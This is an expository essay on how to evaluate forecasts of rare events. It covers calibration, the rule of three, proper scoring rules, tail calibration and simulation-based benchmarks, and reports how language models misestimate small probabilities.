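Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 people with chest pain that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an aortic dissection, and a researcher follows them all up. If the estimate is right, there is a 37% chance that none of them has a dissection. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding none is 90%. A researcher who finds no dissections therefore has little idea whether the chatbot's estimate was right or ten times too high.

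### Bins and event counts

The usual calibration test works well for common events such as rain, but it can miss large errors in forecasts of rare events. A researcher sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of its events that happened. With ten equal bins, the lowest runs from 0 to 10% and pools forecasts of 5% with forecasts of 0.01%. Suppose it holds 500 of each. The forecasts imply an expected total of 25.05 events, nearly all from the 5% group. If the events forecast at 0.01% really have a probability of 0.5%, those forecasts are wrong by a factor of 50, but the expected total rises only to 27.5. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about 5 in either direction, so the bin would still look well calibrated.

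Narrower bins would separate the two groups, but they would also leave almost nothing to count. Even if the forecasts of 0.01% are right, 500 of them will usually produce no event at all. What one can conclude from seeing no events follows from a short calculation. If each of $n$ independent trials has a probability $p$ of producing the event, the chance that none of them does is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

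$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three: if no event occurs in $n$ trials, the rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of "below 1 in 1,000" therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an event.

A correct claim can easily fail this test. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, the chance of seeing no events in 3,000 trials is only 22%, and a single event raises the required number of trials to about 4,700. The rule also gives no lower limit on the rate. After 3,000 event-free trials, the rate could be 1 in 2,000 or 1 in a billion, so the result cannot show that a model's figure was too high.

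Estimating the rate itself requires observing events. With $k$ events, the 95% margin of error is about $2/\sqrt{k}$ of the estimate, so 100 events give a margin of 20%. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, observing 100 events takes about 100,000 cases. The American count of dissections had a margin of about 7%, but only because it covered 9.5 million visits. All these figures assume independent trials. To test a claim that a catastrophe's yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000, the trials would be 3,000 years during which the risk stayed the same.

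A calibration test can also rank a less informed forecaster above a better one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become Pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. Her forecasts are clearly more useful, but her calibration looks much worse, because 20% of her 10% forecasts came true and none of her 0.5% forecasts did.

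### The Brier score and the log score

A proper scoring rule accounts for both calibration and discrimination. It penalizes each forecast, and a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probability. Simple accuracy lacks this property. If a forecast below 50% counts as "no", anyone who gives every 1-in-1,000 event a probability below 50% is 99.9% accurate.

The Brier score for a forecast probability $f$ is $(f-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is $-\log_2 f$ if the event happens and $-\log_2(1-f)$ if it does not. Over the 100 questions about the conclave, the forecaster who picked out the front-runners loses 4.6 bits in total, and the one who gave everybody 1% loses 8.1.

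Even someone who knows the true probability $q$ loses something on average, because the outcome is still a matter of chance. The excess loss is the expected loss beyond that minimum:

$$\text{excess Brier loss} = (f-q)^2$$

$$\text{excess bits} = q\log_2\frac{q}{f} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-f}$$

For an event with a true probability of 0.001, this gives:

| Forecast | Error | Excess Brier loss | Excess log loss (bits) |
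|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 times too high | 0.00008 | 0.0097 |
| 0.0001 | 10 times too low | 0.0000008 | 0.0020 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 times too low | 0.000001 | 0.0085 |
| 0 | "impossible" | 0.000001 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a wrong probability, on average, by the square of its difference from the true one, so the penalty is tiny when both are near zero. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, calling it impossible adds 0.000001 to the expected score, and calling it 1 in 100 adds about 80 times as much. Both errors add less than forecasting 51% for a fair coin, which adds 0.0001.

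The log score depends on ratios, so a forecaster who says zero and then sees the event gets an infinite penalty, which no number of later successes can offset. Short of zero, though, the log score penalizes underestimates surprisingly lightly. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of 1 in a million gets a smaller penalty on average than a forecast of 1 in 100. The forecast of 1 in 100 gets a small extra penalty in 999 cases out of 1,000, while the forecast of 1 in a million gets an extra penalty of about ten bits in the remaining one. For a disease that kills people when doctors miss it, most patients would want the forecast of 1 in a million to be penalized more.

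The table also shows averages that researchers usually can't calculate in practice, because they don't know the true probability. They have only the scores on actual outcomes. In 1,000 cases with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance of no events. Lower forecasts then score better, and "impossible" scores best. A forecaster who says 0.001 beats one who says 0.0001 only because of the few events that happen, each of which gives the first forecaster a 3.3-bit advantage. The expected gap between the two reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 10,000 cases.

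### Clipped forecasts and wrong labels

Researchers often clip forecasts before scoring them, because under the log score a single forecast of zero for an event that happens makes the average infinite. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on two computer games and a model of an epidemic, raises forecasts below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowers those above 0.999 to 0.999. This keeps the log score finite, but all forecasts below 0.001 then score the same, so the score can't be used to tell whether a model distinguishes 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. If the true probability is 0.001, a model that answers 0 receives a perfect score. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, a model loses 0.0014 bits whether it answers 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 or zero.

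Mistakes in the recorded outcomes cause a similar problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can then get a better log score by avoiding probabilities near 0 and 1 than by stating the true probability. They cite an error rate of 1–5% in one set of questions whose answers came from an automated web search. Suppose 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, whether or not the event happened. An event with a true probability of 0.1% will be recorded as happening about 1.1% of the time, so the forecast with the best expected score is 1.1%, which is eleven times too high. Training a model on such data would teach it to exaggerate small risks. The same error rate would hardly matter for common events.

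### Averaging rare and common events together

Benchmarks usually report one average over all their questions, which can hide skill on the rare ones. Someone who always states the correct base rate $b$ has an expected Brier loss of $b(1-b)$, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a base rate of 5%. Paleka and colleagues consider a test with 50 coin tosses and 50 of these rare events. One forecaster predicts all the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses, and averages 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but has enough insight into the coin tosses to cut the loss there to 0.15, and averages about 0.1. The second forecaster gets the better score, although predicting rare events perfectly is far more impressive.

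The imbalance grows as events get rarer. For events with a 1 in 1,000 chance, even perfect forecasts would improve the average Brier score by only 0.001 over always forecasting the base rate. A 0.4% improvement on the same number of coin tosses would have the same effect. The log score helps a little, since the corresponding figure is 1.1%. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together. For very small probabilities, it seems at least as important to report the rare questions separately, because good forecasts on the common ones can otherwise make all three measures look good.

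Separating them does not fully solve the problem, since "rare" can cover a very wide range. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, wanted to compare methods for estimating how often a small language model outputs a particular token (a word or piece of a word). The probabilities ran from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. With squared errors, the most common tokens would dominate any average over that range. The squared difference between the logarithms avoids this, but it is not a proper score, and it is undefined for an estimate of zero, which some of the methods often produced. Earlier researchers had used the Itakura–Saito loss,

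$$\frac{q}{f} - \ln\frac{q}{f} - 1$$

which is proper and depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. So this measure treats underestimates as the worse error, while the log score does the reverse. It is also infinite at zero.

Parulekar and Liu propose a family of measures that includes several of these:

$$B(q \mid f) = \int_q^f \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

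The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, then $\alpha = 0$ gives squared error (apart from a constant factor) and $\alpha = 2$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too high gets the same penalty as one ten times too low. For small probabilities the log score behaves like $\alpha = 1$, which is why it penalizes underestimates only mildly. To average over many events, Parulekar and Liu weight each one so that a given relative error counts about equally however rare the event is.

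The choice of $\alpha$ changed which method scored best. With roughly symmetric penalties, the new method beat the best older one on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. With heavy penalties for guessing too low, the older method could score better because it tended to guess too high. Under any proper score the true probability is the best forecast, so the choice of score matters only for ranking forecasts that are wrong. That ranking should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and anyone who reports a single benchmark score has already made that judgment for readers. These measures also require the true probability, which is unknown in real cases such as a patient with chest pain.

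### Scoring only the disasters that happened

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters by whether they predicted the events that occurred favours those who exaggerate. Newspapers judged economists this way after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when they gave a lot of attention to the few who had predicted it. An Italian court did something similar in 2012, when it convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter after they had failed to warn the public of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila. The country's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015.

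The simulation had 10,000 outcomes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew everything knowable before each outcome, and another knew only the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", had the same information as the first but added 2.5 to every prediction.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best informed | 0.64 | 1.35 |
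| Long-run average only | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist was by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. When forecasters gave full probability distributions and were graded by the log score, the extremist still came last across all outcomes and first on the largest 5%. The best forecaster overall also won on the extremes when she had strong information about each outcome, but disasters are rarely that predictable.

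For yes-or-no events, the size of the incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose that a log score counts events $w$ times as heavily as non-events. The forecast with the best expected score then satisfies

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = w \times \frac{q}{1-q}$$

so the weight multiplies the odds just as a likelihood ratio does, but with no evidence behind it. With a weight of 100, the best answer for a 1-in-1,000 event is 9%. If the non-events drop out altogether, the best answer is 100%, every time. A test made up mainly of confirmed rare diagnoses creates the same incentive, because a model can do well on it by suspecting rare diseases in everyone.

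Selecting cases by the forecast avoids this problem. For example, a researcher can take every case to which a model gave less than 1% and count how many of the events happened. Researchers can also select by the true probability where it is known, as Lee and colleagues do. Statisticians have designed proper scores that put extra weight on extreme outcomes without discarding the rest, and in the simulation these restored the correct ranking. But Lerch and colleagues found that they were generally not much better than ordinary scores at identifying the better forecaster. If the data contain no outcome in the extreme range, some of these scores favour whoever gave that range the lowest probability. The same weakness puts a forecast of "impossible" first after 1,000 cases without an event.

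### Why scores cannot identify the tail

Some questions about rare events are about size, such as how many people a pandemic would kill. The forecast is then a probability distribution over possible sizes, and its tail describes how fast the probability falls as the size increases. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that a forecast with the wrong tail can get an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. This holds for every proper scoring rule, under some technical conditions.

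The proof takes the true distribution $G$ and another distribution $F$ with a heavier tail, and mixes a small share $\lambda$ of $F$ into $G$. For any proper score, the mixture's expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, so a small enough $\lambda$ makes the difference in score as small as one likes. But sufficiently extreme outcomes in the mixture come almost entirely from $F$, however small $\lambda$ is.

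For example, suppose that the true probability of a loss greater than $x$ is $e^{-x}$, that under $F$ it is $1/(1+x)$, and that $\lambda$ is one in a million. The mixture changes the probability of exceeding any given loss by at most one in a million, and it has almost no effect on the score. But it overstates the chance of a loss above 30 by a factor of more than 300,000, giving about 1 in 31 million when the true chance is about 1 in 11 trillion.

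The theorem is about the limit of ever larger sizes, so it does not rule out scoring a single yes-or-no forecast. With enough cases, the log score can distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. Brehmer and Strokorb note that practical questions often concern less extreme quantities, such as the loss that only 1% of outcomes exceed, and that scores work better for some of these. The result matters most for someone extrapolating, for instance from ordinary epidemics to one far larger than any on record, because a good average score on the ordinary ones is no evidence that the extrapolation is right.

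### Testing the tail directly

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, propose checking the tail separately from the score. They choose a high threshold $t$ and calculate an occurrence ratio:

$$\frac{\text{number of outcomes above } t}{\text{sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding } t}$$

This test divides the number of outcomes above a threshold by the sum of the probabilities forecast for exceeding it. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts were too low, and for a forecaster with a calibrated tail the ratio approaches 1 as the threshold rises. Ordinary calibration likewise requires probabilities to add up to the number of events, but here only extreme events count. The sum includes every forecast, whether or not anything happened, so forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating. A further check tests severity, or whether outcomes above the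 threshold exceed it by as much as the forecasts implied.

Allen and colleagues checked tail calibration on 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. They compared two ways of correcting a weather model's output, one using a logistic distribution and the other using a distribution designed for extremes. The logistic version's average score was about 1% better, but its tail was much too light, which made its forecasts of heavy rain unreliable. The other version was close to calibrated, so someone choosing by score alone would have picked the wrong one for flood warnings.

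The method still needs enough events. About 1 measurement in 200 exceeds the highest threshold, 15 mm of rain, which leaves roughly 400 cases in the data. A threshold that 1 in 10,000 exceeds would leave about eight. No single formal test yet covers both occurrence and severity, and the separate tests that Allen and colleagues ran assume that all the forecasts are independent, although one storm can bring heavy rain to several stations. The ratio can also be 1 when a forecaster is too high for some cases and too low for others, because the errors can cancel out. A forecaster who gives every case the base rate will also pass, as in the conclave.

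The occurrence ratio is simple to calculate for a chatbot's answers to yes-or-no questions. It compares the sum of all stated probabilities below, say, 1% with the number of those events that happened. If the sum is 10 but 30 events happened, the probabilities were too low by about a factor of three on average. Reaching a sum of 10 with forecasts near 1 in 1,000 would take about 10,000 questions.

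### Replaying a simulated world

A simulation can supply the missing events, because a researcher can run the same situation many times. Lee and colleagues use Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, among other programs. They let a city develop for 20 or 30 game years without a player, save its state, and write a report on it for the model they are testing. They then run the game from that state 1,000 times with different random numbers, which takes less than two minutes. If a plane crashes within five years in 12 of the 1,000 runs, the probability of a crash is about 1.2%, and they can score the model's forecast against that probability. From 30 saved states, they obtained 940 questions about events with a probability above zero and no higher than 5%.

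The rule of three also applies to the replays, so an event that never happens in 1,000 runs could still have a probability of up to 0.3%. Lee and colleagues left the 826 questions about such events out of the rare-event set. This was reasonable, but it reintroduces, on a small scale, the problem of scoring only events that have happened. An event with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in 1,000 runs. If it does, its recorded probability will be at least 1 in 1,000, and a model that gave the correct probability will seem to have been at least ten times too low, although clipping would hide the difference in this benchmark. Running the game 100,000 times would largely remove the problem for probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

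A harder problem is that the recorded probability depends on the complete saved state, but the model receives only the report. Two cities could have identical reports, for example, while hidden details make the probability of a crash 0.1% in one and 3.9% in the other. The best forecast from the report alone is 2% for both, yet this forecast has an excess loss in each city. Some of a model's measured error may therefore come from missing information, and nobody can tell how much without working out that best forecast.

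Replays show whether a model can turn a description into a sensible small probability, but not whether its estimate of how often dissections occur is accurate, because no report on a simulated city depends on that rate. Simulated worlds are also simpler than the real one, although Lee and colleagues found that upper estimates were too low both in a strategy game and in forecasts of historical measles cases.

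### Checking a model's answers against each other

Without events or a simulator, a researcher can still test whether a model's answers are coherent, meaning that they could all be true together. A specific event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so a type A dissection cannot be more likely than a dissection of any type. The probabilities that something will and will not happen must add up to 100%. If a model says in one conversation that a pandemic has a 1% chance of starting this year, and in another that there is a 99.9% chance that none will, the second answer implies a risk of 0.1%, a tenth of the first, so at least one of the answers is wrong.

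Risks over different periods must also agree. If an event has the same probability $p$ every year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens at least once in ten years is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

which is about 1% for a yearly risk of 0.1%. A model that gives 0.1% for both one year and ten years has probably not thought about the period at all. Its answers could be coherent only if nearly all the risk fell in the first year. Even if the yearly risk changes, the ten-year risk has to be at least as large as that of the riskiest year and no larger than the ten yearly risks added together.

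Adding up a model's probabilities for mutually exclusive hypotheses is particularly useful when the hypotheses are rare. Suppose a model is asked about 200 rare diseases in separate conversations, and gives each a 1% chance of being the main cause of the same patient's symptoms. Only one disease can be the main cause, so the probabilities should total at most 100%, but they total 200%. Their average should be at most 0.5%, and lower still if a common illness could be the cause. Each answer of 1% looks reasonable by itself, and following up one patient would not expose the problem, but the sum proves that the model's probabilities are too high on average.

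The checks are much worse at finding underestimates. If a model divided all of its small probabilities by 100, the parts would still be smaller than the wholes, the yearly and ten-year risks would still roughly agree, and the sums would stay below 100%. Passing the checks is therefore only modest evidence of accuracy. The Istanbul physicians' estimates, for example, were consistent but badly wrong. A failed check proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one. Paleka and colleagues said in 2025 that language models used for forecasting were not very consistent.

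Coherence checks are stronger when data already settle one of the answers. For example, about 1 in 980 emergency patients with chest pain has a dissection, so a model's estimate of 1 in 500 for a rare subtype of dissection in the same population is almost certainly too high. A researcher can establish this without finding any patients with the subtype.

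## How language models estimate rare events

Researchers use "the model's probability" for three things. The *stated probability* is the number a model writes in its answer. The *word probability* is the probability it assigns internally to a particular next word, such as "yes". The *sample share* is the fraction of responses that give a particular answer when the model is asked the same question many times. These three numbers can differ greatly, so a result about one may be weak evidence about the others.

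### Three numbers called a model's probability

A model's stated probability can differ greatly from the sample share. In 100 runs of the same prompt about the invented disease, GPT-4 nearly always gave the correct probability of 2%, so the sample share of that answer was close to 100%. The share measures how consistently a model answers, and a model can consistently give a small number. Similarly, a sensible model that has to answer yes or no will say every time that a man with chest pain does not have an aortic dissection. The sample share of "yes" is then zero, even though the probability is about 1 in 980.

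If a model answers immediately with one word, and the software picks words in proportion to their probabilities, the sample share approaches the word probability. This changes when the model reasons before it answers. If $r$ stands for one possible piece of reasoning, then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{yes} \mid r)$$

Repeated sampling estimates a model's overall probability of answering yes. The probability of the word "yes" at the end of a single attempt is $P(\text{yes} \mid r)$, which depends on the reasoning $r$ in that attempt. If half of the attempts end in a firm yes and half in a firm no, the share of yes answers is 50%, but the probability of "yes" in any one attempt is close to 0 or 100%.

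Stated and word probabilities can also disagree. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* compares them in two older open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, using the records of 660 hospital patients, of whom 43% had sepsis, 16% an irregular heartbeat and 11% heart failure. With the standard prompt, the word probability of "yes" was between 32.3% and 33.7% for every patient and disease. The stated percentages varied far more but were no more useful, since they ranked a patient with the disease above one without it only about 51% of the time. Llama's stated probabilities of heart failure missed the actual frequencies by an average of 77 percentage points, so it must have given most patients a very high probability. When the prompt also mentioned the patient's sex, the gap fell to 1 point, a far larger change than the effect of sex on heart failure risk would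 justify.

A stated probability might also have little to do with how the model acts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. If the stated probability $p$ summarizes everything the model has worked out about whether the patient is ill ($\theta$), then the decision $a$ should contain no further information about it:

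$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

This means that among patients with the same stated probability, the model's decisions should not help predict who is ill. A model that gave random numbers and made random decisions would also pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions shifted as the stated probability rose. Across four medical settings, the decisions did provide extra information about who was ill, but only a little for the strongest models. For those models, the stated number seems to be a fair summary of the estimate they act on. That estimate can still be wrong, since a model may state 5% and act on 5% when the true probability is 1 in 1,000.

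### Rare events in a simulated city

ForecastBench-Sim, the benchmark built on replayed games, compares models' stated probabilities with true ones. In its city simulator, Lee and colleagues asked 24 models the same 25 questions about 15 cities, each saved at two points. The questions covered periods of three to ten game years and included whether a city would have a nuclear meltdown or at least two earthquakes. The rare-event set has 940 questions, with true probabilities of up to 5%.

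Every model overestimated these events on average. The mean true probability was 1.5%, while the models' mean forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored best, with a log-score loss 0.048 bits per question higher than that of a forecaster who knows the true probability. Answering 5% to every question would have had an excess loss of only 0.035 bits, so no model did better than that constant answer.

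That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. To choose 5% for every question, a forecaster has to know that none of the true probabilities is higher, but the prompts mixed rare and common events without marking which were which. A fairer baseline is the base rate, here the average probability of the same event over the same period in the other 14 cities. Forecasting the base rate lost 0.124 excess bits, and 16 of the 24 models did better.

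More capable models overestimated the probability of rare events less. Lee and colleagues ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The index had a rank correlation of −0.68 with the models' mean forecasts and 0.75 with how well they scored on the rare events. This is encouraging for newer models, although even the most capable models in the test gave forecasts that were too high.

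Lee and colleagues' second simulator is FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations compete. They saved eight games at turn 60, replayed each one 1,000 times, and asked the models about events such as a civilization's elimination or a peace treaty between two rivals. The models did considerably worse here.

| | City simulator | Strategy game |
|---|---|---|
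| Rare questions | 940 | 300 |
| Mean true probability | 1.5% | 2% |
| Models' mean forecasts | 5–30% | 13–34% |
| Excess bits, best model | 0.048 | 0.151 |
| Excess bits, worst model | 0.599 | 0.704 |
| Excess bits, base rate | 0.124 | 0.268 |
| Excess bits, always 5% | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| Models that beat the base rate | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

In the strategy game, the link between capability and accuracy on rare events was also weaker, at 0.34, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

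### How a sensible forecaster can look biased

Lee and colleagues chose the rare questions by their true probability, which the models did not have. This can make even an excellent forecaster look biased, so the table does not establish that language models exaggerate rare events.

Suppose a meltdown has a probability of 1% in 80 cities and 30% in 20 others, and nothing in the reports distinguishes the two groups. The best possible forecast for every city is the average, 6.8%. This forecast is perfectly calibrated over all 100 cities, because it implies 6.8 meltdowns, which is the expected number. If a researcher then keeps only the cities where the true probability is at most 5%, the forecast looks almost seven times too high for the 80 that remain. If the researcher keeps only the 20 dangerous cities, the same forecast looks more than four times too low.

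In symbols, if the true probability $q$ varies between cities and the forecaster knows only its average, then $f = E[q]$. As long as some cities are above 5%,

$$E[q \mid q \le 0.05] < E[q] = f$$

so the forecast must be too high on the selected questions. Selecting by true probability at least does not reward exaggeration, as selecting by outcome does, but it uses information that the forecaster never had.

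Lee and colleagues work through a similar case for the opposite end of the problem. Suppose a researcher picks questions so that their true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, although in the full population they average $\bar q$. A forecaster who knows only $\bar q$ then has an expected excess Brier loss of

$$\frac{1}{12} + \left(\bar q - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

If the average is 20%, this comes to 0.173. Somebody who knows nothing and always answers 50% loses only 0.083.

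In the strategy game, selection seems to explain most of the apparent exaggeration. The base rate, which is close to calibrated over the full pool of questions, averaged 17% on the rare ones. The models averaged 21%, only 4 points above a forecaster with no general tendency to exaggerate. On the mid-range questions, where true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95% and averaged 50%, the base rate averaged 48% and the models 31%. The models were also far too low on 50 nearly certain events, where none of them beat a constant answer of 50%.

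The models' main problem in this game was that their forecasts barely followed the true probabilities. On the mid-range questions, the correlation between the two was 0.19, compared with 0.47 for the base rate. A model that gave low probabilities to everything did well on rare events and badly elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first of 24 on the rare questions and 22nd on the mid-range ones, while Gemini 3 Flash ranked 18th on the rare questions and first on the mid-range ones. Across all the models, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.70. Choosing Sonnet 5 for rare events on this evidence would be a mistake, because its low forecasts did not depend much on whether the event was rare.

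The city simulator provides stronger evidence of a real tendency to overestimate. Model rankings on rare and mid-range questions agreed, with a correlation of 0.76, so models did not rank well on rare events simply by forecasting low. On the mid-range questions, some models were too high and others too low, whereas a pure selection effect should have made them generally too low. The models also all read the same reports, so neither selection nor missing information can explain why one averaged 5% and another 30%. Lee and colleagues asked every question about every city whatever its true probability, so a cleaner test would be to add up each model's forecasts over all 3,000 questions and compare the total with the expected number of events.

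Details missing from the reports still account for an unknown part of the error, but probably not all of it. In a third simulator, which modeled an epidemic, Lee and colleagues forecast new infections by applying the standard equations for the spread of a disease to the numbers in the report. This simple forecast beat those of 17 of the 24 models, which had the same numbers.

### One question or fifty

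The results above come from prompts with up to 50 yes-or-no questions. Lee and colleagues also gave eight of the models the questions about five cities in smaller and larger batches, and the batch size greatly affected the results for rare events.

| Questions per prompt | Excess bits, rare questions | Excess Brier loss, mid-range questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.241 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.076 |
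| 4 | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| 25 | 0.095 | 0.065 |
| 50 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.134 | 0.067 |

The models' forecasts for rare events were 15.1 percentage points too high on average when each prompt contained one question, and 7.2 points too high when it contained 50. This difference is the best evidence that some of the overestimation is real, because the events, the reports and the selection were identical in both conditions. The correlation between forecasts and true probabilities stayed between 0.60 and 0.65, so the models mostly lowered their forecasts without getting much better at distinguishing more likely events from less likely ones.

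Part of the difference may come from the example in the prompt. Lee and colleagues included two sample probabilities, 0.65 and 0.03, to show the required format. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 on 24.5% of the prompts with one question, but on only 1.9% of those with two. Excluding every answer of 0.65, from any model, lowers the one-question loss from 0.241 to 0.208. The two-question loss with the same exclusion is 0.139, so copying the example cannot explain the whole difference.

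A batch also lets a model compare events. The city prompts included a question about at least one earthquake and a later one about two or more, and a model given both will probably give a lower estimate for the second. Someone who asks a chatbot about one frightening possibility provides no such comparison, so the one-question results, which are the worst in the table, are closer to ordinary use.

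In the strategy game, moving from single questions to batches reduced the average loss on rare events from 0.556 to 0.332 excess bits, but forecasts on mid-range and nearly certain questions got worse. The forecast probabilities fell in all three groups, which helped only where they had been too high. The two runs were on different dates, and two models ran on different hosts, so some of the change may not be due to batch size.

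Most of the models also ran at their lowest reasoning setting. Raising it by one level for seven models on 200 mid-range questions from the strategy game slightly improved five of them. All seven still gave forecasts that were too low on average. That check included no rare events, but there is limited evidence about them from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which reasons at length regardless of the setting. It came fourth on the city's rare questions but still lost 0.070 excess bits, twice as many as a constant forecast of 5%.

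### Upper limits: too low or too high?

A yes-or-no question specifies the rare event in advance, but when the question is how large an outbreak might become, the forecaster has to decide how far the plausible range extends, usually by giving percentiles. The outcome should exceed the 90th percentile 10% of the time. Setting that percentile too low understates the probability of large outcomes, and setting it too high overstates it.

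Merrill, Lee and Karger reported in *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026) that more capable models set the upper percentiles of their forecasts higher and got worse scores when growth reversed. They showed 27 models the first 60 days of simulated epidemics as unlabeled numbers. Cases were growing exponentially, but an intervention later brought them down. For forecasts 210 days ahead, the rank correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.62. When growth was linear and ended in the same kind of drop, the correlation was +0.61, so a sudden drop is not enough to produce the effect.

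Merrill and colleagues also found the pattern in real data on COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation. They had chosen these cases because growth had reversed, so they added 1,339 measles seasons in American states from 1928 to 1962 without selecting for reversals. More capable models did better at two weeks (+0.64) and worse at 20 weeks (−0.41). In one forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6's output noted that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but its median forecast followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

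In a November paper, the same three researchers and a fourth found what looks like the opposite error. Outcomes should exceed a calibrated 75th percentile at most 25% of the time. Lee and colleagues found that outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 55.8% of the time in the strategy game, 150 turns ahead, and 82.3% of the time for measles, 20 weeks ahead. All 28 models in the measles test set the percentile too low.

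These findings are compatible, because one concerns how often forecasts miss and the other how far. The earlier paper's own figures already point this way. At 16 weeks, only 21% of measles outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentile, when 90% should have, so the upper percentiles were usually much too low then as well. More capable models raised them and covered more of the outcomes. But the score that Merrill and colleagues used measures misses in numbers of cases. For a 90th percentile $u$ and an outcome $y$, its component is

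$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 0.9\,(y-u) & \text{if } y \ge u \\ 0.1\,(u-y) & \text{if } y < u \end{cases}$$

In a hypothetical set of ten outbreaks, each reaches 1,000 cases. A cautious model puts the 90th percentile at 800 every time, which is always too low, and its total loss is 1,800. A second model gives the same estimate for nine outbreaks but extrapolates the tenth to a million cases. Its 90th percentile covers one more outcome than the cautious model's, yet its total loss is about 101,500. Almost all of that loss comes from the single overestimate, even though the model's other nine estimates are too low.

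Something like this seems to have happened with measles. Several models had average losses above 100,000 cases, while the three Mistral models, among the best, had average losses of about 400. Merrill and colleagues attribute the poor scores to ordinary seasons in which cases stayed low, and say these were more common. For measles, that is hard to reconcile with their coverage figure. If 79% of outcomes were at or above the 90th percentile, overshooting was the less common mistake, though it raised the average loss enormously.

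The strategy game results are harder to reconcile. In May, more capable models gave worse numerical forecasts at the longest range (a correlation of −0.42 between capability and accuracy). In November, the correlation was +0.59 overall and positive at every range. The later test used newer models and different questions, and it divided the errors by a typical range for each type of quantity. Any of these changes could have reversed the sign. Running the same models on both sets of questions would help to explain the difference, particularly if the researchers reported separately how often outcomes exceeded each percentile and by how much.

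The choice between models therefore depends on the decision. When Merrill and colleagues converted the measles forecasts into the probability of exceeding a single threshold, more capable models scored better at every threshold tested. A hospital that only needs to know whether cases will exceed its number of beds should probably prefer the more capable model, but a hospital that orders supplies in proportion to the 90th percentile might do badly with that model.

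### Possible causes

Rounding alone cannot account for an average of 30%. People and models both often give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, but rounding to the nearest 5 points changes a forecast by at most 2.5 points, and in the city simulator even the lowest average was 3.5 points too high. Rounding can still matter a great deal for very small probabilities, since rounding 0.1% up to 1% multiplies the estimate by ten.

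Anchoring, or staying too close to a number one has just seen, has better support. Qwen3-8B moved its estimates of ventilator risk by 26 points when researchers changed a made-up previous estimate, and GPT-5 Mini often returned 0.65, an example value in its prompt. Even the lower example, 0.03, was twice the mean true probability of the rare events. Lee and colleagues did not vary the examples, so it isn't clear how much the examples affected models that did not copy them exactly. Changing them to 0.002 and 0.0004 would be an easy way to test this.

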